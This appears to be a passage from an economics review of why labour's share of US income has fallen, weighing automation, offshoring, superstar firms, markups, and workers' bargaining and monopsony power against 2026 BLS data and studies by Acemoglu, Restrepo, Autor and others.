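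The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly productivity release of August 2026. The release reports average pay but not median pay, so it cannot show how the median worker fared in 2026. It includes two price indexes, so pay can be adjusted by each and the results compared. The last column divides hourly pay by the price index for business output.

| Period | Output per hour | Average hourly pay, consumer prices | Average hourly pay, output prices |
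|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to second quarter of 2026 | +20.0% | +9.2% | +12.2% |
| 2024 | +3.0% | +2.5% | +3.4% |
| 2025 | +2.1% | +1.6% | +1.9% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +2.2% | −0.1% | −1.2% |

Since 2017, pay has lagged productivity by nearly 11 percentage points when adjusted for consumer prices and by 8 points when adjusted for output prices. The choice of price index therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 11-point gap, and the rest reflects the lower labour share. In 2024, there was a gap with one index but not with the other.

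The effect reversed in 2026. Output prices rose by 4.9% over the year to the second quarter, more than consumer prices did. Economists who object that consumer prices exaggerate the gap would therefore find an even larger gap using output prices for that year. Higher oil prices may be one reason, since the United States produces and exports a lot of oil.

The gap measured in consumer prices narrowed to 1.7 points over the year to the third quarter. Measured in output prices, pay probably fell by about half a percent, judging from the change in the labour share.

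The comparison also depends on the starting year. The annual growth rates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for 2021 to 2025 add up to a productivity gain of 8% and a slight fall in average pay, measured in consumer prices. It would be misleading to conclude that pass-through failed completely, because the base year is 2020, when the pandemic put many low-paid people out of work and so raised the average pay of those who still had jobs. The average came down again when the low-paid returned. High inflation in 2022, when real pay fell by 4.2%, accounts for the rest of the fall.

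### The fall of 2025 and 2026

The latest fall in the labour share came mostly from faster growth in output prices. By definition, the share falls when output prices and productivity together grow faster than hourly pay. In 2025 output prices rose by 2.4%, productivity by 2.1% and hourly pay, before adjusting for inflation, by 4.3%, so the share barely moved. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity growth was almost the same, at 2.2%, and pay growth slowed to 3.7%, but output price growth doubled to 4.9%, and the labour share fell from about 54.7% to 52.9%. A sudden wave of automation would be more likely to show up as faster productivity growth.

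Companies kept most of the money from higher prices. Labour costs per unit of output rose 1.4% over that year, while all other payments per unit, including profits, interest, depreciation and taxes, rose 9.0%.

Productivity plays a larger role in the corporate data. The Bureau calculates the output of nonfinancial corporations from the incomes they generate, and by this measure their productivity rose by 5.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8% and their profits per unit rose by 18.7%.

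Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains to a decade of older automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and capital spending, rather than to AI. He thinks AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate income in fewer companies (Roytburg 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter. Daco thinks the labour share could fall below 50% if a few firms keep collecting the gains.

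Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations was unusually high through early 2026, having moved to a higher level after the pandemic. Phillips links this to workers' bargaining position, which was briefly strong during the pandemic and has weakened since. If the shift began around then, generative AI can't have started it, because few companies used the technology before 2023, but it could have added to the shift later.

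Some researchers believe that AI is already holding down pay. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, sees signs that AI is replacing workers in some sectors, especially young and inexperienced ones, but said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" overall, Reuters reported. AI may also lower labour's share of income through investment. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, whose servers wear out quickly. This raises depreciation, which reduces labour's share of gross income even if the owners make no extra profit.

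Manufacturing uses more industrial robots than any other part of the American economy, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that its productivity fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019. Recent national productivity growth came from other sectors, where automation is usually software, which is harder to count than robots.

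National data cannot settle the question, because different causes can produce the same labour share. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $56 in wages. It can install machines and cut its wage bill to $53, or keep all its workers and raise its prices by 5.7%. Labour receives 53% of sales either way, but only the first case involves automation. Productivity data would help distinguish the two cases at a single company. But national totals combine companies that automate with companies that raise prices, and trade, recessions and tax changes affect all of them.

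National statistics also cannot show what would have happened in the United States without automation. Karabarbounis concludes that economists have no strong consensus on the deeper causes of the decline, but considers automation and changes in product markets, such as the growth of large firms with low labour shares, the more plausible explanations. *Labour share developments over the past two decades*, another OECD paper, uses industry and firm data and finds that technological change in the production of investment goods and greater participation in international supply chains both reduced labour shares. The effect of technology was much smaller for highly skilled workers, a difference that a single national labour share would not show.

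## Industry data on displaced and newly created work

Industries automate at different times and to different degrees, so comparing them can help separate causes that national totals mix together. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used US industry accounts to estimate how much work machines had displaced since 1947 and how much new tasks had brought back. Because nobody records tasks passing from people to machines, they inferred both amounts from labour shares, which in the task model fall when machines take over tasks and rise when new tasks for people appear.

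### Splitting the growth of the wage bill

The calculation starts with the growth of the US wage bill per head of population and splits it into four parts that add up to the total:

- The productivity effect is the growth of GDP per person, whatever caused it.
- The composition effect arises when production moves between industries with different labour shares.
- The substitution effect is the change in an industry's labour share that follows from a change in wages relative to the cost of capital.
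- The change in task content is whatever remains of the change in the industry's labour share.

The size of the substitution effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8, an estimate by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 57%, a drop of 5%, while its wages, adjusted for workers' productivity, rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. Because the elasticity is below 1, the rise in relative wages would on its own increase the labour share by (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × 10%, or 0.8%. The share instead falls by 5%, so the change in task content is about −5.8%.

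Acemoglu and Restrepo averaged these remainders over five years. They counted negative remainders as displacement and positive ones as reinstatement, then added up each group across industries, weighting each industry by its share of the national wage bill.

| Contribution to annual growth, in percentage points | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.40 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
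| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Composition and substitution (what is left) | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |

Before 1987, displacement and reinstatement cancelled each other out. Over the next thirty years, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the shift in tasks cut labour demand by about 10%. In manufacturing, displacement alone cut labour demand by about 30%.

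The table also shows that annual growth of the wage bill fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Slower growth of GDP per person accounts for almost three quarters of that fall, and the shift in tasks accounts for most of the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, since new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation adds little to it, but the calculation does not test this.

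### What else the remainders could contain

Displacement and reinstatement are both residuals, meaning what remains after the other terms are accounted for. Estimates of displacement can therefore include the effects of growing markups or monopsony power, moving labour-intensive work abroad, or spending more on software that statisticians count as investment.

The method also sorts industries by the sign of the remainder, so random errors that raise labour shares would count as reinstatement and those that lower them as displacement, in roughly equal amounts. Part of the near-perfect balance before 1987 could therefore be noise, although the five-year averages reduce it. The net change in task content, which went from about zero to −0.35% a year, is more reliable because random errors largely cancel out.

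The method can also miss real changes. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced demand for corporate librarians while creating work for web designers. If both happen in one industry within five years, the estimates show only the difference between them.

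To check their interpretation, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared changes in task content since 1987 with three measures of automation, such as robot use, and four measures of new tasks, such as the share of workers in occupations with many new job titles. All seven were related to task content in the expected direction, but each alone accounted for only 8% to 18% of the variation between industries. The link with routine jobs also weakened after they controlled for the difference between manufacturing and other industries. The residuals therefore partly reflect automation and new tasks, but these tests leave most of the variation unexplained.

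The results hardly change with other plausible elasticities. Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested the older view that technology only makes workers or machines better at their existing tasks, without moving tasks between them. If that were true, total factor productivity would have had to grow several times as fast as it did to produce the observed labour shares. This is good evidence against the older view, but it does not rule out markups or offshoring as explanations for those shares.

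### Productivity growth and an industry's labour share

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, started from productivity rather than residual labour shares. They studied what happened to an industry after its total factor productivity rose, using data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Because productivity is calculated from the same output and employment data as the outcomes, the two could be falsely correlated. To address this, Autor and Salomons replaced each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in other countries.

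When an industry's productivity rose by an extra 2.6%, its hours worked fell by about 1% over the next five years, relative to other industries, and its labour share fell by about half a percent. Real output rose by about 1.2% while its money value fell by 0.6%, so prices must have dropped by nearly 2%, and much of the gain went to customers. The wage bill fell about as much as hours, so pay per hour barely changed compared with other industries.

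Some of those customers were other businesses, which hired more people when their supplies became cheaper. Higher national income also raised demand across the economy. Autor and Salomons estimate that over the 37 years, productivity growth reduced employment by about 8% in the industries where it occurred but raised total employment by about 18%.

They found no similar recovery for the labour share. Effects on other industries slightly deepened the loss, and the estimates imply a total fall of about 10%, or 6 percentage points from an average share of 67%. The fit over time is poor, though:

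| Period | Actual change in labour share per year | Change predicted from productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | +0.51% | −0.29% |
| 1980s | −0.46% | −0.37% |
| 1990s | −0.26% | −0.20% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.86% | −0.23% |

In the 1970s, industries with fast productivity growth did not lose labour share. The negative relationship between productivity growth and labour share appeared in the 1980s and stayed about as strong afterwards. It cannot explain why labour share fell faster after 2000, when productivity growth was slowing. Either productivity growth began displacing more labour than the estimates capture, or something else was also reducing the labour share.

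Autor and Salomons measured productivity growth from all sources, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from automation. When they used patents instead of productivity, their results for employment and the labour share were similar but less precise.

### New kinds of work since 1940

Job titles give more direct evidence of new tasks. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and Census Bureau staff look up each description in an index of tens of thousands of titles. When staff repeatedly come across a job that isn't in the index, managers can add it. In *New Frontiers* (2023), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded additions that only reworded an old title. The remaining additions included airplane designer in 1950, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018.

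"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

These numbers are approximate because the Census Bureau does not count workers by detailed title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 40% of its workers do new work. They checked this against individual records from the 1940 census. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more of their workers in new titles, but less than proportionally, so the method may overstate new work where new titles are common. The bureau also rarely removes obsolete titles from the index, which leads the method to understate new work.

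A new job title doesn't always describe a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people first earned a living by recommending wine, because the job had become common enough to list. The 60% figure therefore includes work that has become more specialised as well as work that is new, and it doesn't mean that technology created most of today's jobs.

From 1940 to 1980, much new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since then, most has been in highly paid professions, with low-paid services second. College graduates who would once have entered new middle-paid occupations moved into new professional ones. Among workers with no more than a high school education, new jobs in personal and health services replaced most of the lost middle-paid ones. New work can therefore keep people employed without preserving the pay that similar workers used to earn.

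To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of all US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's tasks and job titles. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks. Job titles reflect more of what an occupation produces, so they counted a patent that resembled those as augmentation, meaning technology that improves or extends what the occupation offers. An automatic mail-processing machine from 1976 counts as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers. A patent can count as both. For example, software that augments computer scientists often automates clerks' work.

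Occupations exposed to automation patents also tend to be exposed to augmentation patents. Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new job titles about 1.8% faster, but automation patents made little difference after controlling for augmentation.

Rising demand for an occupation could both attract inventors and create new job titles. Autor and colleagues therefore also used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later invention. They estimated that 10% more augmentation raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more automation lowered it by 0.42%. Augmentation raised total pay by 0.40%, only slightly more than employment, so the gain came mainly from more jobs rather than higher pay per worker. These estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they can't show whether employment or pay rose in the country as a whole.

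After 1980, the same increase in augmentation patents brought only about half as many new job titles as before, and automation patents appeared to reduce labour demand more. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too coarse to establish whether the effect of automation patents grew. The job-title and patent data do not rely on labour-share data, but they point to the same weakening of reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from residuals. Markups or accounting rules are therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern.

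### Which workers lost ground

Displacement may also widen pay gaps between workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in the supplement to *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, define a group's exposure to it by multiplying three numbers for each industry and adding up the results:

share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's concentration in the industry's routine jobs × percentage fall in the industry's labour share

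Suppose an industry's labour share falls by 20% and two groups of workers each earn 30% of their pay there. Members of the first group are twice as likely as the industry's average worker to hold a routine job, so the industry adds 12% (0.3 × 2 × 20%) to that group's exposure. Members of the second group are half as likely, so the industry adds 3% to theirs.

In an article on the robotics site Robohub, Acemoglu says that exposure to displacement accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in US wage inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016. The figure covers gaps such as the one between graduates and people who left school early, but not inequality within each group, such as between two graduates of the same age and sex.

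A large percentage can have causes other than automation, because the third number in the formula is the fall in the labour share, and other things can lower that share too. Acemoglu and Restrepo also use a version that includes only the part of the fall driven by automation, which partly answers this objection. But many of the most exposed workers were in manufacturing, where they also faced Chinese competition and weakening unions, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well those effects are separated from automation's.

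### Cheaper machines

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman offered a simpler explanation in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). They attributed about half of the worldwide fall in labour shares to firms using more computers and other equipment because these had become much cheaper relative to labour.

Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In an economy with a labour share of 60%, halving the cost of capital relative to wages would lower the share to about 56% if the elasticity is 1.25, but raise it to about 63% if the elasticity is 0.8.

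The explanation therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1, which Autor and Salomons call a nonstandard assumption. Acemoglu and Restrepo report estimates for individual firms between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity for a whole industry is higher because customers can switch to firms that use more machines, but the estimate of 0.8 already includes this switching. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin also found that much of the US decline came from within-industry changes unrelated to the relative cost of labour and capital.

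Cheaper equipment may still lead firms to automate more tasks, which lowers an industry's labour share whatever the elasticity. When equipment prices and labour shares fall together, automation might therefore explain the fall in labour shares. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that economists cannot infer the true elasticity from national data.

### Work moved abroad

Elsby and colleagues considered offshoring a leading explanation for the decline in the American labour share. Offshoring can look much like automation in the accounts. Suppose a company adds $100 of value a year and pays $60 in wages. If it stops doing a task that cost $20 in wages and buys the result from a foreign supplier for $16, wages fall to $40 and value added falls to $84, because the $16 is the supplier's output. The labour share falls from 60% to 48%. If the company instead buys a machine that costs $16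 a year in depreciation and interest, wages also fall to $40, but value added stays at $100 because those costs are paid out of it, so the labour share falls to 40%. The 2019 estimates count both cases as displacement.

Industry data can partly separate the effects of automation and offshoring. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that offshoring was associated with losses in task content, as Elsby and colleagues would expect, but in different industries from those affected by automation. Allowing for offshoring and Chinese imports barely changed the relationship between automation and task content. Automation and offshoring thus seem to have reduced labour shares separately.

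Offshoring is a less convincing explanation for the worldwide fall in labour's share of income, because the share also fell in China, India and Mexico, which received much of the work that rich countries sent abroad. It could have fallen there for other reasons, or because the new export factories used more capital than local firms did.

Imports of finished goods, by contrast, shrink an industry without necessarily changing how the remaining firms produce, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no relation between Chinese imports and task content. But Autor and colleagues found that occupations exposed to Chinese competition gained fewer new job titles after 1990, even accounting for their job losses. These occupations had shown no such slowdown in the previous two decades. Trade may therefore have weakened reinstatement in a way that doesn't show up in industry labour shares.

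### Why the explanations add up to too much

Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed the competing explanations in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) and concluded that the effects estimated in these studies add up to many times the actual decline. One reason is that many studies compare industries, firms or regions and then apply the result to a whole country. If labour shares fall by 5% in industries with many robots and stay level elsewhere, robots may explain the difference but not necessarily the national trend, because automation in one industry also changes wages, prices and sales in the others. Some causes also tend to occur together, so the same part of the decline can be attributed to different causes in separate studies.

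In *The Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), Drago Bergholt, Francesco Furlanetto and Nicolò Maffei-Faccioli compared the effects of automation, cheaper investment goods, firms' growing market power and workers' shrinking market power in the United States. They used an economic model to predict how each would move the national statistics, and estimated all four together to avoid counting the same decline twice. They found that automation was the main cause of the long-run decline, and that rising markups were important in the last two decades. They also found that capital and labour complement each other, so cheaper capital may have raised the labour share. The ranking depends on the model's assumptions about what each cause looks like in the data, and market power is easier to observe in the accounts of individual companies.

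## Firm data on superstar companies

Labour's share of an industry's income can fall even if no company pays out a smaller part of its income in wages. Suppose one company pays 70% of its value added to workers and another company of the same size pays 40%. Labour's share of their combined value added is 55%. If customers switch to the second company until it produces 70% of their combined value added, labour's share falls to 49% (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%).

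In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue that shifts in sales between companies account for most of the fall in the US labour share. They define superstar firms as highly productive companies that take a large part of their industry's sales and pay out a small part of their income as wages.

### Why large firms pay out less

In their model, a firm's labour share is

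labour share = α / m

- α is labour's weight in production, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour.
- m is the markup, the price divided by the cost of one more unit.

If α is 0.84, the labour share is 70% at a firm with a markup of 1.2 and 40% at a firm with a markup of 2.1. The most productive firms can charge less than their rivals and still earn a larger margin because their costs are much lower. Large firms also spread the pay of headquarters staff over more sales.

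Sales might move to such firms for several reasons. Customers who compare prices online or buy from abroad are quicker to leave expensive producers. Social networks become more useful as more people join them. Walmart could afford inventory-tracking technology that smaller retailers could not.

In the model, tougher competition forces each firm to cut its markup, which raises that firm's labour share, but it also shifts sales to the most productive firms, which have the lowest labour shares. These effects on the total labour share cancel exactly if firms' productivity follows a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for populations with many small members and a few very large ones. The total labour share falls only if the most productive firms are further ahead than a Pareto distribution implies.

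### What the US census shows

Autor and colleagues tested the idea with the US Economic Census, a survey of business establishments held every five years. They used data from 1982 to 2012 on six sectors that make up about 80% of US employment and output. The census records value added only for manufacturers, so for the other sectors they measured payroll as a percentage of sales.

Sales became more concentrated in the largest firms, and labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, a one-percentage-point rise in the market share of an industry's 20 largest firms was associated with a fall of about 0.23 points in payroll's share of value added.

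That relationship is too weak to explain much of the decline. On average, the 20 largest firms in a manufacturing industry gained 0.87 percentage points of market share every five years, while payroll's share of value added fell by 2.18 points. Since each point of market share gained goes with a 0.23-point fall in payroll's share, the rise in concentration accounts for only 0.2 points of the decline, or about 9%.

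The case for superstar firms therefore rests more on a decomposition, which splits an industry's labour share into two parts:

industry's labour share = average firm's labour share + covariance term

The average counts every firm equally. The covariance term is negative when large firms have lower labour shares than small ones. Autor and colleagues calculated how much each part changed among firms that survived from one census to the next, and accounted separately for firms that opened or closed.

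Payroll's share of manufacturing value added fell by 16.1 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. A decline in the average surviving firm's payroll share accounted for 2.9 points. Autor and colleagues attribute the remaining 13.2 points, the covariance term in their decomposition, to reallocation among surviving firms. Firm closures lowered the overall share by about 5 points, and new firms raised it by about the same amount.

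Outside manufacturing, the total changed much less. The table shows changes in payroll as a percentage of sales, in percentage points:

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Openings and closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
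| Utilities and transport (from 1992) | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance (from 1992) | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Reallocation reduced the ratio in every sector, but in retail and wholesale the average firm's ratio rose by about as much. National accounts, which measure value added in all sectors, show a clearer fall outside manufacturing. Finance is the exception in the table, and its sales and costs are the hardest to measure.

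### Which plants drove the fall

The word "reallocation" is misleading, because the covariance term can change without any sales moving between firms. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, each with a labour share of 60%, and one of them makes half the sales. If that firm cuts its labour share to 40%, the industry's share falls from 60% to 50%. The unweighted average across firms falls by only 0.2 points, so the other 9.8 points are counted as reallocation.

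*The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2020) used census data on individual manufacturing plants to distinguish between these possibilities. Labour's share of manufacturing value added fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the median plant's labour share rose by about 3 points.

They first calculated how much manufacturing's labour share would have fallen if each plant had kept its labour share from 1982, or from the year it opened, and only plant sizes had changed. It would have fallen by 1 point instead of 19, so shifts like the one between the two companies at the start of this section explain almost none of the decline. They then held plant sizes constant and let labour shares change. Among plants that operated throughout the period, this accounted for 4 points of a 22-point fall. Most of the decline came from plants whose labour share dropped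 while they grew.

Kehrig and Vincent compare plants with low labour shares to shooting stars rather than superstars, because most did not keep a low share for long. Of the plants in the lowest fifth of their industry by labour share, nearly 60% had left that group five years later. Their labour shares typically rose over those five years by almost as much as they had fallen over the previous five.

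These results are compatible with the formula, since a firm that becomes more productive can raise its markup and gain customers at the same time. But they contradict the idea that American manufacturing shifted toward companies that had always paid out little in wages. When Autor and colleagues used other decompositions, they also found a larger role for changes within the biggest firms.

### Competing explanations

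A growing firm's labour share can drop for reasons other than a higher markup. If employers can pay workers less than they contribute, the formula needs a third term, ν, which is the fraction of a worker's contribution to revenue that the worker receives:

labour share = ν × α / m

A firm with a labour share of 40% might have a markup of 2.1, an α of 0.84 and a ν of 1. It might instead have a markup of 1.2 but have automated so much work that α is only 0.48. Or it might have a markup of 1.2 and an α of 0.84, and pay workers 57% of what they contribute. Economists need evidence on prices, machines, wages and profits to distinguish these cases.

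| Explanation | What changes | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar firms | The most productive firms gain sales | The total markup rises but the typical firm's does not |
| Weaker competition | Most firms raise their markups | The typical firm's labour share falls |
| Automation in large firms | α falls in large firms | Large firms use more capital, even if markups stay the same |
| Weaker bargaining power | Workers get less of their firm's profit | Workers at profitable firms lose their extra pay |
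| Monopsony power | ν falls | Pay falls further below workers' contribution |

### Market power and the measurement of markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup of listed US companies rose from 1.2 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2016. If markups had risen that much across the whole economy and α had not changed, labour's share would have fallen by a quarter, from 62% to about 47%, far below its actual level in the 2010s.

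Part of the discrepancy may come from how economists average markups. The labour share depends on the inverse of the markup, so the relevant average is the harmonic mean, which very high markups affect less than the ordinary average. If two firms have equal sales and markups of 1.2, and one raises its markup to 3 while sales stay equal, the ordinary average rises to 2.1. That would imply a 43% fall in labour's share, but the true fall is 30%. Kehrig and Vincent cite work by Chris Edmond, Virgiliu Midrigan and Daniel Xu in which most of the rise in markups disappears with better weights. In manufacturing, however, Autor and colleagues found that different weights halved the rise under one method of estimating markups and barely affected it under others.

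Researchers also often assume that all firms in an industry use the same technology, which can distort their markup estimates. They estimate α for the industry and divide it by each firm's labour share to get the markup. If the industry's α is 0.6 and a firm's labour share is 40%, the estimated markup is 1.5. But if that firm has automated more than its competitors, so that its own α is 0.44, its actual markup is only 1.1.

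In *Not a Typical Firm*, Hubmer and Restrepo (2023) allowed technology to differ between large and small firms and averaged markups using the harmonic mean. They found no net increase in the markups of listed manufacturers between 1980 and 2012. In other sectors, sales moved to firms with higher markups, which reduced labour's share by about 6%, though lower markups within firms partly offset this.

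Hubmer and Restrepo assume constant returns to scale in their estimates. But *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* (2024, revised April 2026) reports that larger firms have higher returns to scale than smaller firms in the same industry. If so, Hubmer and Restrepo may have underestimated large firms' markups.

In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), Simcha Barkai estimated the cost of capital in the US by multiplying the capital stock by the return that investors require. This cost had fallen as a share of income, along with labour's share, so the remainder, pure profit, had risen. The result favours market power over automation as the explanation for labour's falling share, because automation should raise spending on capital. But nobody can observe the required return directly. If capital is worth three years of income, an estimate that is one percentage point too low moves 3%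 of income from the cost of capital to profit.

High markups also don't guarantee high profits, because markups compare price with the cost of making one more unit, which leaves out most spending on research, advertising and headquarters. *The Rise of Negative Earnings and Demand Shifting Investment* (Gosselin and Zhang, 2026) documents that the percentage of US companies reporting losses grew between 1980 and 2019, while companies' spending moved away from production costs. Some of the spending outside production pays wages, so labour's share can fall less than markups alone would suggest.

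Evidence on typical firms suggests that competition did not weaken generally. Autor and colleagues estimated by one method that the average manufacturing markup, weighted by firm size, rose from about 1.2 to 1.8 between 1982 and 2012. But the median markup was flat or fell under some methods. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and patents, which suggests that their leading firms won customers through better technology.

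Price data fit the superstar model less well. In that model, the most productive firms charge less than their competitors. Kehrig and Vincent found that plants with low labour shares charged more than competitors for similar products, and that their prices rose as their value added grew. They think these plants benefited from strong demand, perhaps for a popular brand or a new product, and note that they also spent more on advertising. The price data cover only products that can be meaningfully measured in physical units, such as tonnes, so the finding may not apply to all of manufacturing.

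### Automation in large firms

Hubmer and Restrepo offer an explanation that does not require rising markups. A carmaker that automates welding must buy robots and pay engineers to reorganise the plant and program the machines. The engineering costs about the same however many cars the company makes, so large firms have more reason to automate.

In a US survey of 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018, the largest 1% of firms in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms between the median and the 75th percentile in size, and three times as likely to use robots. Large manufacturers have also become more dependent on capital. Hubmer and Restrepo estimate that 1% more capital raised the output of the largest listed manufacturers by 0.11% in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 0.31% after 2000.

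In their model, cheaper machines lead large firms to automate more tasks, which lowers α and the total labour share. The typical firm does not automate further. It still needs workers alongside its machines, and its labour share rises when machines become cheaper. The model predicts that the median manufacturer's labour share rose by 3.6 points between 1982 and 2012, close to the actual rise of 3.0 points, which Hubmer and Restrepo did not use to fit the model. The model thus removes an important objection to the automation explanation, that cheaper machines should have reduced the labour share at most firms.

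Hubmer and Restrepo attribute the entire fall in manufacturing's labour share to cheaper capital. In retail, they attribute about 20% of the fall to stronger competition, which moved sales to firms with high markups, and most of the rest to cheaper capital. These percentages assume that nothing else affected labour shares or concentration, so a loss of workers' bargaining power would be counted as automation. In the model, firms grow because their costs fall, which should lower their prices, but Kehrig and Vincent found rising prices. Hubmer and Restrepo respond that changes in demand for individual firms' products could be added to the model.

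Firooz, Liu and Wang (2022), in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, also model large firms as more likely to automate, which helps them gain more sales. Firms that automate need fewer workers per sale, which may be why Autor and colleagues found that sales became concentrated faster than employment.

### Bargaining power and monopsony power

Workers' share can also fall because they receive less of their employer's profit. Suppose a company has $100 of value added. Its workers could earn $55 elsewhere, its capital costs $25, and the remaining $20 is extra profit. If workers can bargain for half of the extra profit, labour's share is 65%. If they lose that power, labour's share falls to 55%, even though prices, machines and sales stay the same.

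Stansbury and Summers argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that this happened across the United States. Workers used to earn more if they belonged to a union, worked for a large firm or worked in a profitable industry, and these premiums have shrunk. Stansbury and Summers estimate that this extra pay fell from about 12% of the net value added of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s. They also point out that unemployment could fall further than before without causing inflation. Weaker bargaining power would explain this, since employers face less pressure to raise wages when jobs are plentiful. Growing market power would not, because firms that restrict output to raise prices also hire fewer people.

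Kehrig and Vincent's plant data provide some indirect evidence that workers had weak bargaining power. Plants with low labour shares produced about 2.8 times as much value added per worker as other plants but paid similar wages. Workers with strong bargaining power would probably have obtained part of the difference. However, a general loss of bargaining power should have reduced labour's share at many plants, whereas the median plant's share rose.

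Monopsony power can hold down pay even when workers never had a claim on their employer's profit. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022) that workers at the average US manufacturing plant receive 65 cents of each additional dollar they generate. For manufacturing as a whole, the gap between pay and contribution narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has widened sharply since. Monopsony power therefore cannot explain why manufacturing's labour share fell in the 1980s and 1990s, though it may have contributed later.

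Kehrig and Vincent consider monopsony power an unlikely cause because plants with low labour shares pay normal wages. But normal wages don't rule it out, because workers at these plants may contribute much more than workers elsewhere and so could still be paid far less than they contribute.

However, Hubmer and Restrepo cite an estimate by David Berger, Kyle Herkenhoff and Simon Mongey that employment has become less concentrated among a few employers since 1982, and that this raised labour's share by 3 percentage points. But employers can have monopsony power even without concentration, for instance when changing jobs is difficult.

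Workers at firms with low labour shares may also receive benefits that payroll data do not record. Branikas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Superstar Firms the Best Places to Work?*, used data from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. They argue that large firms can provide good working conditions more cheaply than small ones and offer them partly in place of wages. Profits then rise and the measured labour share falls, even though workers are better off. This explanation is less plausible for manufacturing, where plants with low labour shares do not pay lower wages than others.

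### Europe and the years after 2012

Autor and colleagues report that concentration rose as labour shares fell in other rich countries too. They doubt that weak enforcement of competition law is the main cause, because Europe's competition authorities have been stricter with large firms than America's.

Between 1995 and 2013, the total labour share fell by about 8 points in the United States but held steady or rose in about half of the 24 countries that the OECD examined, including France, Italy and the United Kingdom. *Labour share developments over the past two decades* finds that sales moved towards firms with low labour shares in the countries where the total fell. Among the most productive firms, labour's share declined mainly because new firms with low labour shares joined the group. Pak, Pionnier and Schwellnus describe these newcomers as capital-intensive, which fits automation better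 than it fits established firms using their power to raise prices.

Cho, Manaresi and Reinhard (2025), in *Superstars, shooting stars, and the labour share*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kehrig and Vincent. They find that, across countries, sales moved to firms with persistently low labour shares and shooting stars mattered little. Kehrig and Vincent found the same pattern for American firms as for plants, so the results probably differ because the studies cover different countries, sectors or periods.

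The firms that Cho and colleagues identify are productive and use a lot of capital, but pay low wages. Automation could explain the heavy use of capital, while the low wages could reflect monopsony power, workers' weak bargaining power or less skilled staff. A single explanation therefore seems unlikely to account for the rise of low-labour-share firms in every country.

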